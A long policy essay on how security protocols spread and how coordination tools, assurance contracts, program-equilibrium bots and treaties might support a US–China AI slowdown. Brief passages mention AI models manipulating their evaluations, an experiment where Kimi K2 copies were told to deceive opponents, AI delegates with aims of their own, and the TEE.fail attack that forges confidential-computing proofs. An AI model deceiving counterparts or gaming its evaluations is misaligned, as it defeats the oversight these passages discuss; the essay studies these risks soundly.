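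Thaler and Aboba recognized that some protocols are more of a burden than a benefit at first and become worthwhile only later. These protocols can also succeed, but the first users lose what they put in if nobody else adopts them. Good technical design had little effect on whether a protocol caught on. Good security also had little effect, because attackers seldom bother with a protocol until many people use it.

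### Encrypted websites

Encryption prevents anyone between a website and its visitors from reading or altering the pages. A site needs a certificate to offer encryption, and in 2015 most owners had to pay for one and install it by hand. That September, Let's Encrypt, a project of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, began using automated software to issue free certificates. It issued its millionth in March 2016 and its billionth in 2020.

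The share of Firefox connections that are encrypted rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and has stayed there since (Internet Security Research Group, 2025). In the United States the share is close to 95%. In Chrome, the share rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and then levelled off, according to Google data cited in PPC Land's *Chrome enforces secure connections by default in October 2026*. The two browsers have different users, which probably explains much of the difference between their figures.

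A site that adopted encryption benefited immediately because its visitors' browsers already supported it, so it didn't need a critical mass of other sites to do the same. For many small sites, the benefit was lower than the cost, but Let's Encrypt reduced that cost almost to nothing. More than 60% of the sites that use encryption now get their certificates from Let's Encrypt, according to APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026).

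Free certificates weren't the only cause, and the group's executive director doesn't claim all the credit in *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025). Browser makers had also begun to penalize unencrypted sites, and they are still adding pressure. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome would ask users for permission before first opening any public site without encryption, starting with the version due in October 2026.

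Let's Encrypt also needed some cooperation before it could start. Browsers accept certificates only from authorities they trust, and a new authority could have waited years for every browser to add it. IdenTrust, an established authority, vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates, so only one company had to consent. IdenTrust sold certificates itself and had no obvious reason to help a nonprofit give them away.

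### Signed names

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into a machine's numerical address. An attacker who plants a false entry can send visitors to the wrong machine. DNSSEC, first standardized in 1997, adds digital signatures that expose false entries.

DNSSEC has spread very slowly. Geoff Huston, in APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), noted that about a third of users had providers that checked the signatures, but only 3.2% of lookups in one large sample were for signed names. Multiplying the two suggests that the protection worked about 1% of the time. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that in 2025, 36% of lookups were checked, but only 7% of domains had working signatures. CircleID points out that the 7% is the better guide to what domain owners have chosen, because a user's internet provider usually decides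 whether to check.

Huston attributes DNSSEC's limited adoption to the work and the benefits falling on different people. DNSSEC protects visitors only if the domain's owner has signed it and their provider checks signatures. Every level above the domain, such as .com, must also be signed. Even then, a browser normally can't tell whether the signatures were checked, so it still has to examine the site's certificate. DNSSEC became even less useful once nearly every site had a certificate.

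Lewis (2024), in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, agrees that the economics are unfavorable but suspects that the design also discourages adoption. A faulty signature can take a domain offline. The design doesn't rule out wide use, however. In the Netherlands, where owners had financial incentives to sign, about 60% of .nl domains were signed by early 2023.

Supporters now want to copy Let's Encrypt by automating the work. Several national registries, including those for Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, already do this successfully. But .com, which accounts for 42% of the world's domains, can't do the same until ICANN, which oversees such domains, approves. The critics are right in this case, because adoption by the largest group of potential users has to wait for a joint decision.

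DNSSEC could also have become more useful through DANE, a 2012 design that would have put websites' keys directly into signed DNS entries so that sites no longer needed certificate authorities. Huston thinks DANE might have been widely adopted if it had been available in the mid-1990s. By the time engineers had refined it in 2021, the existing certificates were so well established that switching was too burdensome.

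### Signed routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. A false announcement can divert traffic from its destination. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube in Pakistan and accidentally made it unreachable for much of the world for about two hours.

In the usual defense, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record showing which network may announce them, and other networks reject any announcement that contradicts the record. The regional address registries began offering this system in 2011. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reports that more than half of routes using the older and more common kind of address had records by 1 May 2024. Across all routes, coverage reached 67% on 29 June 2026, according to *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (Ipregistry, 2026). *Routing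 Security Update* (Gorman, 2026) credits education, outreach and service providers' requirements, so some of the growth wasn't entirely voluntary.

Publishing records has spread faster than rejecting bad routes. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) explains that publishing carries little risk and has clear benefits, while a network that rejects routes may drop legitimate traffic by mistake. Publishing a record protects the publisher's own addresses, while rejecting bad routes mostly protects other people's.

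A routing record has an effect only if networks reject announcements that contradict it, but not every network has to. Enough of the largest networks now do so that these announcements rarely reach more than a third of the internet, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. Those few networks gave all later adopters a good reason to publish records, even alone. A tool's critical mass may therefore depend less on the number of users than on which users join first.

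Adoption grew gradually elsewhere for fifteen years, but China was the largest holdout until this year. Between April and July 2026, a single central body, the national registry, raised coverage of Chinese routes from 4% to 81% by publishing records for the country's main carriers. The record for China Mobile's backbone alone grew from 69 authorizations to 19,975.

These records show who may announce an address but don't verify the rest of the path traffic will take. Engineers designed stronger systems that sign every step, but Gill, Schapira and Goldberg pointed out in *Let the Market Drive Deployment* (2011) that these provide no security benefit until many networks use them. They hoped networks would adopt the systems to attract paying traffic. In their simulation, about ten early adopters were enough to bring in most of the internet, according to a post in the mailing-list thread *Do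 Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*.

Randy Bush (2011), a network engineer writing in the same thread, objected that the simulation might depend on false assumptions about how networks choose routes. He also asked whether operators would accept having their routing depend on the registries, which he called an administrative monopoly. *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) reported a more hopeful result from an earlier simulation, in which a low cost of switching could make up for small benefits to early adopters.

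Networks have hardly used full path signing. One reason may be that they can't safely refuse unsigned routes during the transition. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013) notes that earlier analyses usually assumed networks would refuse these routes, which is reasonable only after everyone has switched. A lighter system for checking paths is much newer, and about 0.5% of networks had published records for it in early 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

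| Tool | What one user gains by acting alone | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted websites | Protection for all its visitors | About 80% of Firefox connections, over 95% in Chrome |
| Signed route records | Protection wherever large networks filter | 67% of routes |
| DNSSEC | Protection for visitors whose providers check | 7% of domains |
| Full path signing | Almost nothing | Hardly any |

The order fits the formula well, but four tools are a small sample, and they also differ in cost and difficulty. Adoption speed also matters to anyone hoping to slow an AI race. Even the most successful tool took five years to approach its ceiling, and route records took thirteen years to cover half of the main routing table.

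### AI tools that already have customers

Forethought expects several kinds of coordination technology to spread commercially, because companies have clear reasons to pay for faster and cheaper facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and matchmaking. Matchmaking is an exception at first, because a network for finding useful contacts is worth little when few people have joined, so Forethought suggests starting it in small communities.

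Automated negotiation needs almost no critical mass of users when only one side has to have the software. In a 2021 pilot, Walmart used a chatbot from Pactum to renegotiate terms with suppliers, who only had to answer its messages. Walmart reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. Pactum raised another $54 million in June 2025, so investors evidently expect it to gain more customers.

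Two parties can agree to arbitration without anyone else's consent. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued entirely on documents. A human arbitrator reviews its draft before issuing a decision. The tool is much narrower than the system Forethought sketched, but it addresses two of the obstacles Forethought identified, the need for trust and the need for courts to enforce the result, because the association already had a reputation and courts already enforced its awards. The tool could rely on the standing of an older institution, as Let's Encrypt did.

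There is also some evidence for AI facilitation. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, people in small groups preferred group statements written by Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. The participants were study volunteers, so this shows that the tool can work but not that anyone will adopt it. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed and voted on ideas for the area's future, and Google's Jigsaw unit used language models to summarize the results. At least 80% of voters agreed on more than 2,000 of the ideas. The exercise needed only one organizer, the local government, to start it.

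None of these uses involved enemies, but a reader of Forethought's sketches raised a problem that could appear even among ordinary businesses. If AI delegates tell the truth and keep their promises while human negotiators exaggerate and back out, the first people to use delegates will get worse deals, and b in the formula would be negative. A co-author replied that a delegate could still withhold information, and might earn a reputation for honesty that few individual people could match. A reputation takes many deals to build, so the reply applies best to companies that negotiate often. Two governments negotiating one AI treaty would have much less opportunity to build one.

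### Confidential monitoring

Forethought is less hopeful about confidential monitoring, the tool most relevant to an AI slowdown. The tool needs a large investment before it works, and many of its benefits would go to people who didn't pay for it, so Forethought thinks it will need money from governments or philanthropists. Forethought also suggests some commercial starting points, such as confirming that a company has withheld only legally protected documents from a lawsuit, or that its suppliers meet ethical standards, without identifying them.

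Trusted execution environments, the sealed areas inside some chips, are an important component of coordination technology that already has a market. Their commercial use is called confidential computing. Customers want it because it keeps their data secret from the cloud companies whose machines they rent, and they get this benefit even if nobody else uses it.

With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, an iPhone sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running software Apple has published for outside inspection. In arms control terms, the phone is the verifier and the server is the prover. WhatsApp and Google introduced similar services in 2025. In a survey published in December 2025 by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, 18% of organizations said they used the underlying technology in live systems and another 57% said they were testing it.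 The group promotes the technology, so the true shares may be lower.

Forethought's pessimism may therefore apply more to the complete system than to its parts. Businesses are paying engineers to improve sealed hardware and ways to prove which software a machine is running. Nobody has a comparable commercial reason to prove that a data center contains no undeclared chips, or to let a rival's inspectors check.

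### Whether commercial tools would suit rival states

Aarne and Petrie warned that commercial designs usually guard against weaker attackers than a foreign government. A cloud customer mainly fears that a hacker or a dishonest employee will steal its data through software, but a rival government controls the building the machines are in, so it can take them apart.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to intercept data passing between a processor and its memory. The attack extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors and let the researchers forge the proofs that NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on. Chipmakers generally exclude this kind of physical attack from the protection they promise, which is a reasonable commercial decision but would be disastrous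 in a treaty.

Thaler and Aboba found that weak security seldom prevents a protocol's early success, so buyers may make a tool popular long before anyone has tested it against a government. The two also note that engineers can sometimes repair a successful protocol later if its design allows for extensions. Revealing a flaw in 2025 is much better than discovering it after a treaty depends on the hardware. But the repairs needed for a treaty might raise the price for ordinary customers, who would gain little from them.

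Commercial growth could also produce two separate networks. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose making their products compatible with others, even when compatibility would benefit society overall. Governments also have security reasons to oppose it. The Chinese chipmaker Hygon already builds its own form of sealed computing into server processors. China and a rival government would each be reluctant to trust proofs from the other's chips, so even with a million users on each side, there might still be no tool that both governments accept.

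China's adoption of route records is the best evidence on the other side. The records rely on an international system of registries, and China joined it without a treaty or any known American concession. A tool that had grown through small, self-interested steps therefore reached a rival state. But the signed records only confirm which network announces which addresses, which anyone watching the routing system can already see. Verifying AI development, by contrast, would involve some of each country's most secret information.

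Commercial adoption is therefore most useful for getting tools built, tested and made cheaper. It can also give both countries engineers and auditors who know how the tools work. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt coordination technology more slowly than businesses, although the stakes in diplomacy may be much higher. It lists diplomacy among the areas that may need deliberate help.

### Collusion and concentrated power

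A tool that helps rivals reach good agreements also helps them reach bad ones. Forethought's list of dangers includes price-fixing, criminal networks, AI companies acting together against the rest of society, and small groups plotting coups. Confidential tools are the most worrying because outsiders can't see what their users have agreed on.

Landlords have already provided an example. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that competing landlords gave the company confidential data and that the software used it to help them keep rents high. RealPage denied wrongdoing. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, it would have to stop using competitors' recent private data to set rents. The arrangement described in the complaint closely resembles a neutral system that receives secrets from several parties and finds terms that suit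 them all, though the parties here were landlords and did not include tenants.

The formula suggests that this kind of use may come early. Suppose again that a tool costs 10 and has a standalone benefit of 2. If each additional member of a cartel is worth 5 to the others, joining is worthwhile for a firm once it has two partners. If 10,000 tenants could use the same tool to bargain together, but each gained only 0.001 from every other tenant who joined, each would need 8,000 others. Small groups with a lot at stake can therefore reach critical mass long before the public does. They can usually afford better tools too, and Forethought warns that the computing cost of facilitation and negotiation could favor wealthy users.

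Forethought makes three arguments for going ahead anyway. The benefits could be very large, and include helping society organize against collusion and coups. Somebody will probably build these tools in any case, so careful people should start early and influence which versions spread. And some tools seem hard to misuse, such as facilitation that everyone can observe, or widely available software that finds weaknesses in an organization's rules. Forethought calls its position "defense-favoured" and admits it hasn't yet worked out which versions are safest.

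The argument that the tools are coming anyway is persuasive for automated negotiation, which already has paying customers. It is less persuasive for confidential monitoring, which Forethought expects the market to neglect. If a monitoring system appears mainly because governments and philanthropists paid for it, they will bear more of the responsibility for what its first users do with it. The hope that society will use the tools to defend itself also depends on the public getting them in time, and the numbers above give reason to doubt that it will.

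Another commenter on Forethought's sketches worried that if AI systems negotiate, arbitrate and monitor for everyone, whoever manipulates them could influence all the resulting agreements, as could a system with aims of its own. One author was more concerned about manipulation by people, and suggested running older, cheaper models alongside the main ones and investigating any disagreement. That might catch a compromised model, but it offers no protection when users collude and the software does exactly what they ask.

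Some safeguards would also reduce the technology's commercial appeal. Letting regulators inspect confidential deals would deter cartels, but it would also discourage honest companies with secrets to protect, which raises c for the users who were supposed to fund the technology. Forethought would instead put early effort into groups that the market may reach late, including whole societies and governments negotiating with each other. These groups also have the most difficulty reaching a critical mass without help.

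## Commitments that bind only if others join

Large groups have trouble reaching a critical mass because the first members are worse off until enough others join. A conditional commitment avoids this loss because it binds nobody until enough people have signed. Crowdfunding sites use this rule when they charge a project's backers only if pledges reach the target, and many treaties take effect only after a certain number of governments have ratified them.

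### Ten developers and a threshold

Suppose ten AI developers are racing. A developer that pauses gives up 4 units of benefit, but its pause makes everyone safer, which is worth 1 unit to each developer, including itself. A developer that pauses alone therefore ends up 3 units worse off. If all ten pause, each gains 10 and gives up 4, so each is 6 units better off than in the race. But whatever the others do, each developer does better by 3 units if it keeps racing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

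Now suppose the developers can sign a pledge that takes effect only if at least six of them sign. If fewer than six sign, nobody has to pause and nobody loses anything. If exactly six sign, each signer gets 6 − 4 = 2, and each of the four outsiders gets 6 without pausing. No signer wants to withdraw, because the pledge would fail and that signer would get 0 instead of 2. No outsider wants to join either, because a seventh signer would get 3 instead of 6.

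| Signatures required | Payoff to each signer | Payoff to each outsider | Chance that enough are willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 93% |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 74% |
| 10 | 6 | No outsiders | 35% |

The payoffs are for a pledge that gets exactly the number of signatures it needs. In the last column, each developer is assumed to have a 10% chance of refusing for reasons of its own, such as having a chief executive who doesn't believe in the danger.

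That column makes the low thresholds look better than they are because it leaves out free-riding. There are 210 possible groups of six, and every developer would rather be one of the four who don't sign. Dixit and Olson found the same problem with voluntary meetings. If nothing settles who should sign, each developer signs about 42% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and they reach six signatures only about 20% of the time.

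If the pledge takes effect only when all ten developers sign, none of them can free-ride, because one refusal means nobody is bound to pause. But any one developer can veto the pause or demand something in return for signing.

The example also assumes that outsiders do the signers no harm. If each outsider reduced every signer's payoff by 1, perhaps by winning away customers, six signers would each end up with −2. Seven would break even, and at least eight would have to sign for them to gain. A low threshold is therefore a poor choice when the likely outsiders are strong competitors.

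### Paying developers to sign

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguishes two reasons people don't help build a dike against a flood. They may fear wasting their work on a dike that never gets high enough, or they may hope that others will build it without them. An assurance contract, his term for a promise that binds only if enough others make it, removes the first reason. If it binds only when everybody signs, it also removes the second.

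Even then, the contract can fail. If signing takes any effort, a developer that expects another to refuse won't sign, so the expectation of refusal can be self-fulfilling.

In Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, a sponsor pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract misses its threshold. Suppose the pledge needs all ten developers and the bonus is 1. A developer who refuses gets 0 whatever the others do. A developer who signs gets 6 if the other nine sign and 1 if any of them refuses. Signing is better in both cases, so all ten sign and the sponsor pays nothing.

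This holds only if the contract needs everyone, or if the signers can keep outsiders from enjoying the benefit. With a threshold of six, six developers sign and four free-ride, as before. The bonus still helps developers that can't agree on who should sign. In the mixed equilibrium, a bonus of 1 raises the chance of reaching six signatures from about 20% to about 45%. The sponsor would never owe more than 5, because the contract fails only when five or fewer sign.

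In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested refund bonuses on groups of ten students. Each project needed pledges of 300 experimental dollars within two minutes. Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, so funding any of them would make the group better off.

| If the project failed, contributors received | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
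|---|---|---|
| Their money back | 43.5% | 86 |
| Their money and a 20% bonus | 60.5% | 29 |
| Their money and a 20% bonus on pledges from the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

The difference between the two bonus schemes could be due to chance, but paying only for early pledges saved the sponsor money. Without a bonus, groups that started slowly rarely recovered, apparently because people took the slow start as a sign that others were free-riding.

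A newer experiment is closer to the pledge of six. Owners decided whether to sell to a buyer who needed several of their assets, and holdouts could earn more than sellers. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), by the second half of the sessions the bonus had raised sales by 35% and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often. Tabarrok invented the mechanism and worked on both experiments, so independent replications would be useful.

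Tabarrok's guarantee assumes that the sponsor knows what the good is worth to everyone. When he instead assumes that people's valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the most profitable contract for a large group succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. The essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who value the good above some minimum. Ten AI developers would be easier to study than a million strangers, but they would have more reason to hide what a pause is worth to them.

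The bonus can't win over a developer that prefers the race to a universal pause. Such a developer would sign only if it expected the pledge to fail. Tabarrok makes modest claims for the mechanism. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) says it can produce some types of public goods privately, and Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) suggests bridges, harbors and canals but allows that fleets and armies may need different institutions. An AI pause between great powers is closer to fleets and armies.

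### Promises that refer to each other

Conditional promises can also be circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) points out that if two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their promises.

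They solve this by making each promise depend on the other side's promise, not on what the other side later does. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive with everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer never leaves a spouse worse off than the alternatives, so both can hire one and cooperate even though they will divorce only once.

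Kalai and his co-authors prove that a rich enough set of conditional commitment devices can support any possible outcome of a two-player game, provided it gives each player at least as much as that player could get if the other tried to hold its payoff down. Each player remains free to play without committing to anything. In principle, two rivals can therefore reach full cooperation in a single round by voluntary promises alone, if devices exist that bind them to those promises.

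Computer programs are a natural candidate for such commitments. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. His simplest example cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual restraint and 2 for an open race. Two players who submit this program get 3 each, and a player who switches to a different program gets at most 2. Tennenholtz also proves a more general result for any number of players.

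This is a strong example for critics of coordination technology, because the two players must agree on every character of the code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that even a change that has no effect on how the program runs, such as an added comment, makes the other copy defect.

### Cooperating with strangers

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that can cooperate with programs that aren't copies of itself. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its proofs are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

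When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. They cooperate anyway, for the following reason:

1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program would find it, learn that the other cooperates, and so cooperate.
3. The programs' system of logic can therefore prove that *if* the statement "both cooperate" has a proof, the statement is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
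5. So a proof that both cooperate does exist. Both programs find it and cooperate.

This also works for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks that version in Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof.

The two FairBots can come from different authors and use different programming languages. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that four quite different programs all cooperate with one another. Three of them search for proofs. The fourth cooperates with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program and copies its answer. The program that accepts only exact copies of itself does not reach cooperation with any of the four.

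### What the programs still share

Some prior coordination is still needed, because each program has to be able to read the other. Tennenholtz assumes that the players have agreed on a programming language and on a computer that runs both programs. FairBots also need compatible systems of logic. Barasz and colleagues show that these systems needn't be identical, or even consistent with each other, as long as both include a common core strong enough for the argument above.

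Binding execution is the hardest requirement for rivals to meet. The program one side reads must be the program that later runs. A developer could show its rival a FairBot and then run something else, so under these results rivals must trust the machine that runs the program instead of each other's promises. Sealed hardware might help if both sides trusted its maker.

Duclaux and colleagues note that a "program" in this theory could also be a company's bylaws or a country's constitution. A government can read a rival's constitution but can't prove what a future legislature or court will do with it.

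Duclaux and colleagues show that mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because the best reply to a program that always defects is to defect. The theory therefore shows that rivals can cooperate, but not that they will choose to. Still, a developer risks very little by submitting FairBot first. FairBot does worse than a program that always defects only against opponents that would cooperate with such a program, and there are probably few of those among AI developers. So a developer can adopt this conditional program before it knows whether anyone else will, whereas pausing alone would be too risky.

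### Language models as readers

Real programs are much harder to analyze than FairBot. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) calls formal proof hopeless in practice for an opponent's arbitrary program. In a 2013 open tournament where programs received one another's code, the top three ignored that code and played randomly. Language models offer an alternative to formal proof because they can read code or plain English and judge how its owner is likely to behave.

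Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to predict from code whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but even a 2% error rate would worry a government if one mistake could make it lose the race. An opponent would also have a strong incentive to write code that caused such mistakes.

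The researchers then had copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 read one another's earlier code and write programs to play repeated games. They told some copies to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped. They also simulated a population in which the more successful of these types became more common. Readable code made cooperation possible in these tests but didn't guarantee it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the type told only to maximize its payoff took over.

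Glass used strategies written in English instead of code. Nine strategies, each a short document, took turns deciding whether to share a sum of money or keep it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and worked out what the decider's strategy required. The winner shared only with strategies that would share with it, and the one that always kept the money came last. Sharing was cheap in this game, however, because receiving a share was worth about five times what giving one cost.

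The winning strategy is circular in the way Kalai and his colleagues described. When players use it against each other, sharing and keeping are both consistent with its text. The players depended on a common interpreter, Claude, to pick the good outcome, and it chose sharing.

Two of the other conditional strategies took from each other because they had different rules for players who share with everyone. One punished such players for subsidizing exploiters, and the other punished anyone who took from them. AI companies that all wanted a slowdown could similarly disagree about whether to penalize a lab for selling chips or models to a country outside the slowdown.

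### Treaties that wait for ratification

Governments have used thresholds for much longer than programmers. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has one of the strictest. It takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors when diplomats finished the text. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but it has never taken effect. The United States and China signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was mirroring the American position. Its withdrawal left 35 of the 44 required ratifications in place.

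The treaty was never likely to get all 44 ratifications. If each state had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify was only about 10%. The threshold gave each reluctant state a veto but no new reason to join. India, for example, had opposed the treaty during the negotiations and resented a list that made its consent necessary.

Most nuclear powers stopped testing anyway. In the 25 years after the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested. The others could evidently tolerate not testing without a binding guarantee, which suggests that the strict condition protected them from a risk many were willing to take.

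Other treaties have used lower thresholds or weighted countries by importance. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 states, including industrialized countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with 36%, rejected it in 2001, the other countries could not reach the threshold without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A threshold well below unanimity can therefore still give one country a veto, which it can use to win concessions.

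The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did much better. It needed ratification by only 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals, and it took effect in January 1989. Members also restricted their trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Those countries still benefited from the protection of the ozone layer, but they lost that trade, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. The protocol is close to Tabarrok's case in which signers can withhold a benefit from everyone else.

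Latin America's 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region was to take effect only once every eligible state had joined, but any government could waive that condition and be bound at once. Most did, though Brazil and Chile kept the condition until 1994. States that wanted full assurance could wait for it without blocking the treaty for the others.

An AI agreement could borrow from several of these. It could take effect once its members held most of the world's AI computing power, rather than once a list of countries had joined, and members could sell advanced chips only to one another. The United States and China would each still have a veto, because any slowdown would need both of them.

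### Plans that start with Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from those two vetoes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. In terms of the ten developers, neither country can pause alone, and even a threshold of two is too low.

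Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition and bring in everyone else. They would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on holdouts where necessary. As under the Montreal Protocol, countries that stayed out would be at a disadvantage. This is more plausible for AI than for most technologies because advanced chips come from a few factories.

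Under the agreement's severe terms, members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took, and would have to approve and monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Scher and his co-authors admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist. They propose to build up to it in stages.

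Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would ask for much less at the start. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman 2026), she argues that the two governments should negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or models getting better at manipulating their evaluations. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was arriving faster than safeguards, both sides would slow or pause specified work. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying is the better strategy.

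This adds a second condition, so the promise binds only if the rival has made it too and only once the danger is close. That could make it much easier to sign, since neither government has to give up anything now and neither knows which of them will be ahead when the promise takes effect. But by the time a warning sign appears, one side may well be ahead, and that side will have a strong reason to argue that the sign hasn't really appeared. Some signs, such as how much of a company's research is done by AI, are also hard to measure from outside. Wagman acknowledges that evaluators inside companies can't answer the questions rival governments have about each other.

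### The September calls and the antitrust suit

Company leaders came closer to a joint promise in September 2026. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) calls what the leaders offered "new commitments". But support for a slowdown is weaker than a conditional commitment, which would name the companies that have to join, specify what each must stop doing, and bind them all once the last one signed.

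Companies have a legal reason to avoid being that specific. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

American antitrust law lets competitors reach the same decision separately but restricts what they can agree on together. Public statements leave room to argue about whether there was any agreement, but a signed pledge to slow down if five rivals also sign would leave almost no room for that argument. The companies could argue that the pledge made the public safer, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an engineers' society, which had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids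 would lead to dangerous buildings.

Suspicion of conditional promises is reasonable. Kalai and his colleagues point out that when every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price can become each shop's best strategy, because no shop can win customers by undercutting the others. A pledge to slow down would use the same device to limit what companies build, which could leave customers with worse products or higher prices.

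Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right, since a company can admit outside evaluators on its own but can't negotiate a joint limit on training without antitrust risk. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

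Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to compare testing methods, but it offers less protection for a joint slowdown. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer doesn't stop customers from suing, and customers brought the September suit. Only Congress could reliably rule out such suits, and an exemption broad enough to do so might also protect an agreement to keep out smaller rivals.

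Amodei's next proposal would make much of this dispute unnecessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Companies don't have to agree with one another to obey a law, so an antitrust plaintiff would have much less to challenge. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use regulation for their own benefit. That worry is reasonable for any rule an industry leader proposes, though this one would also bind Anthropic.

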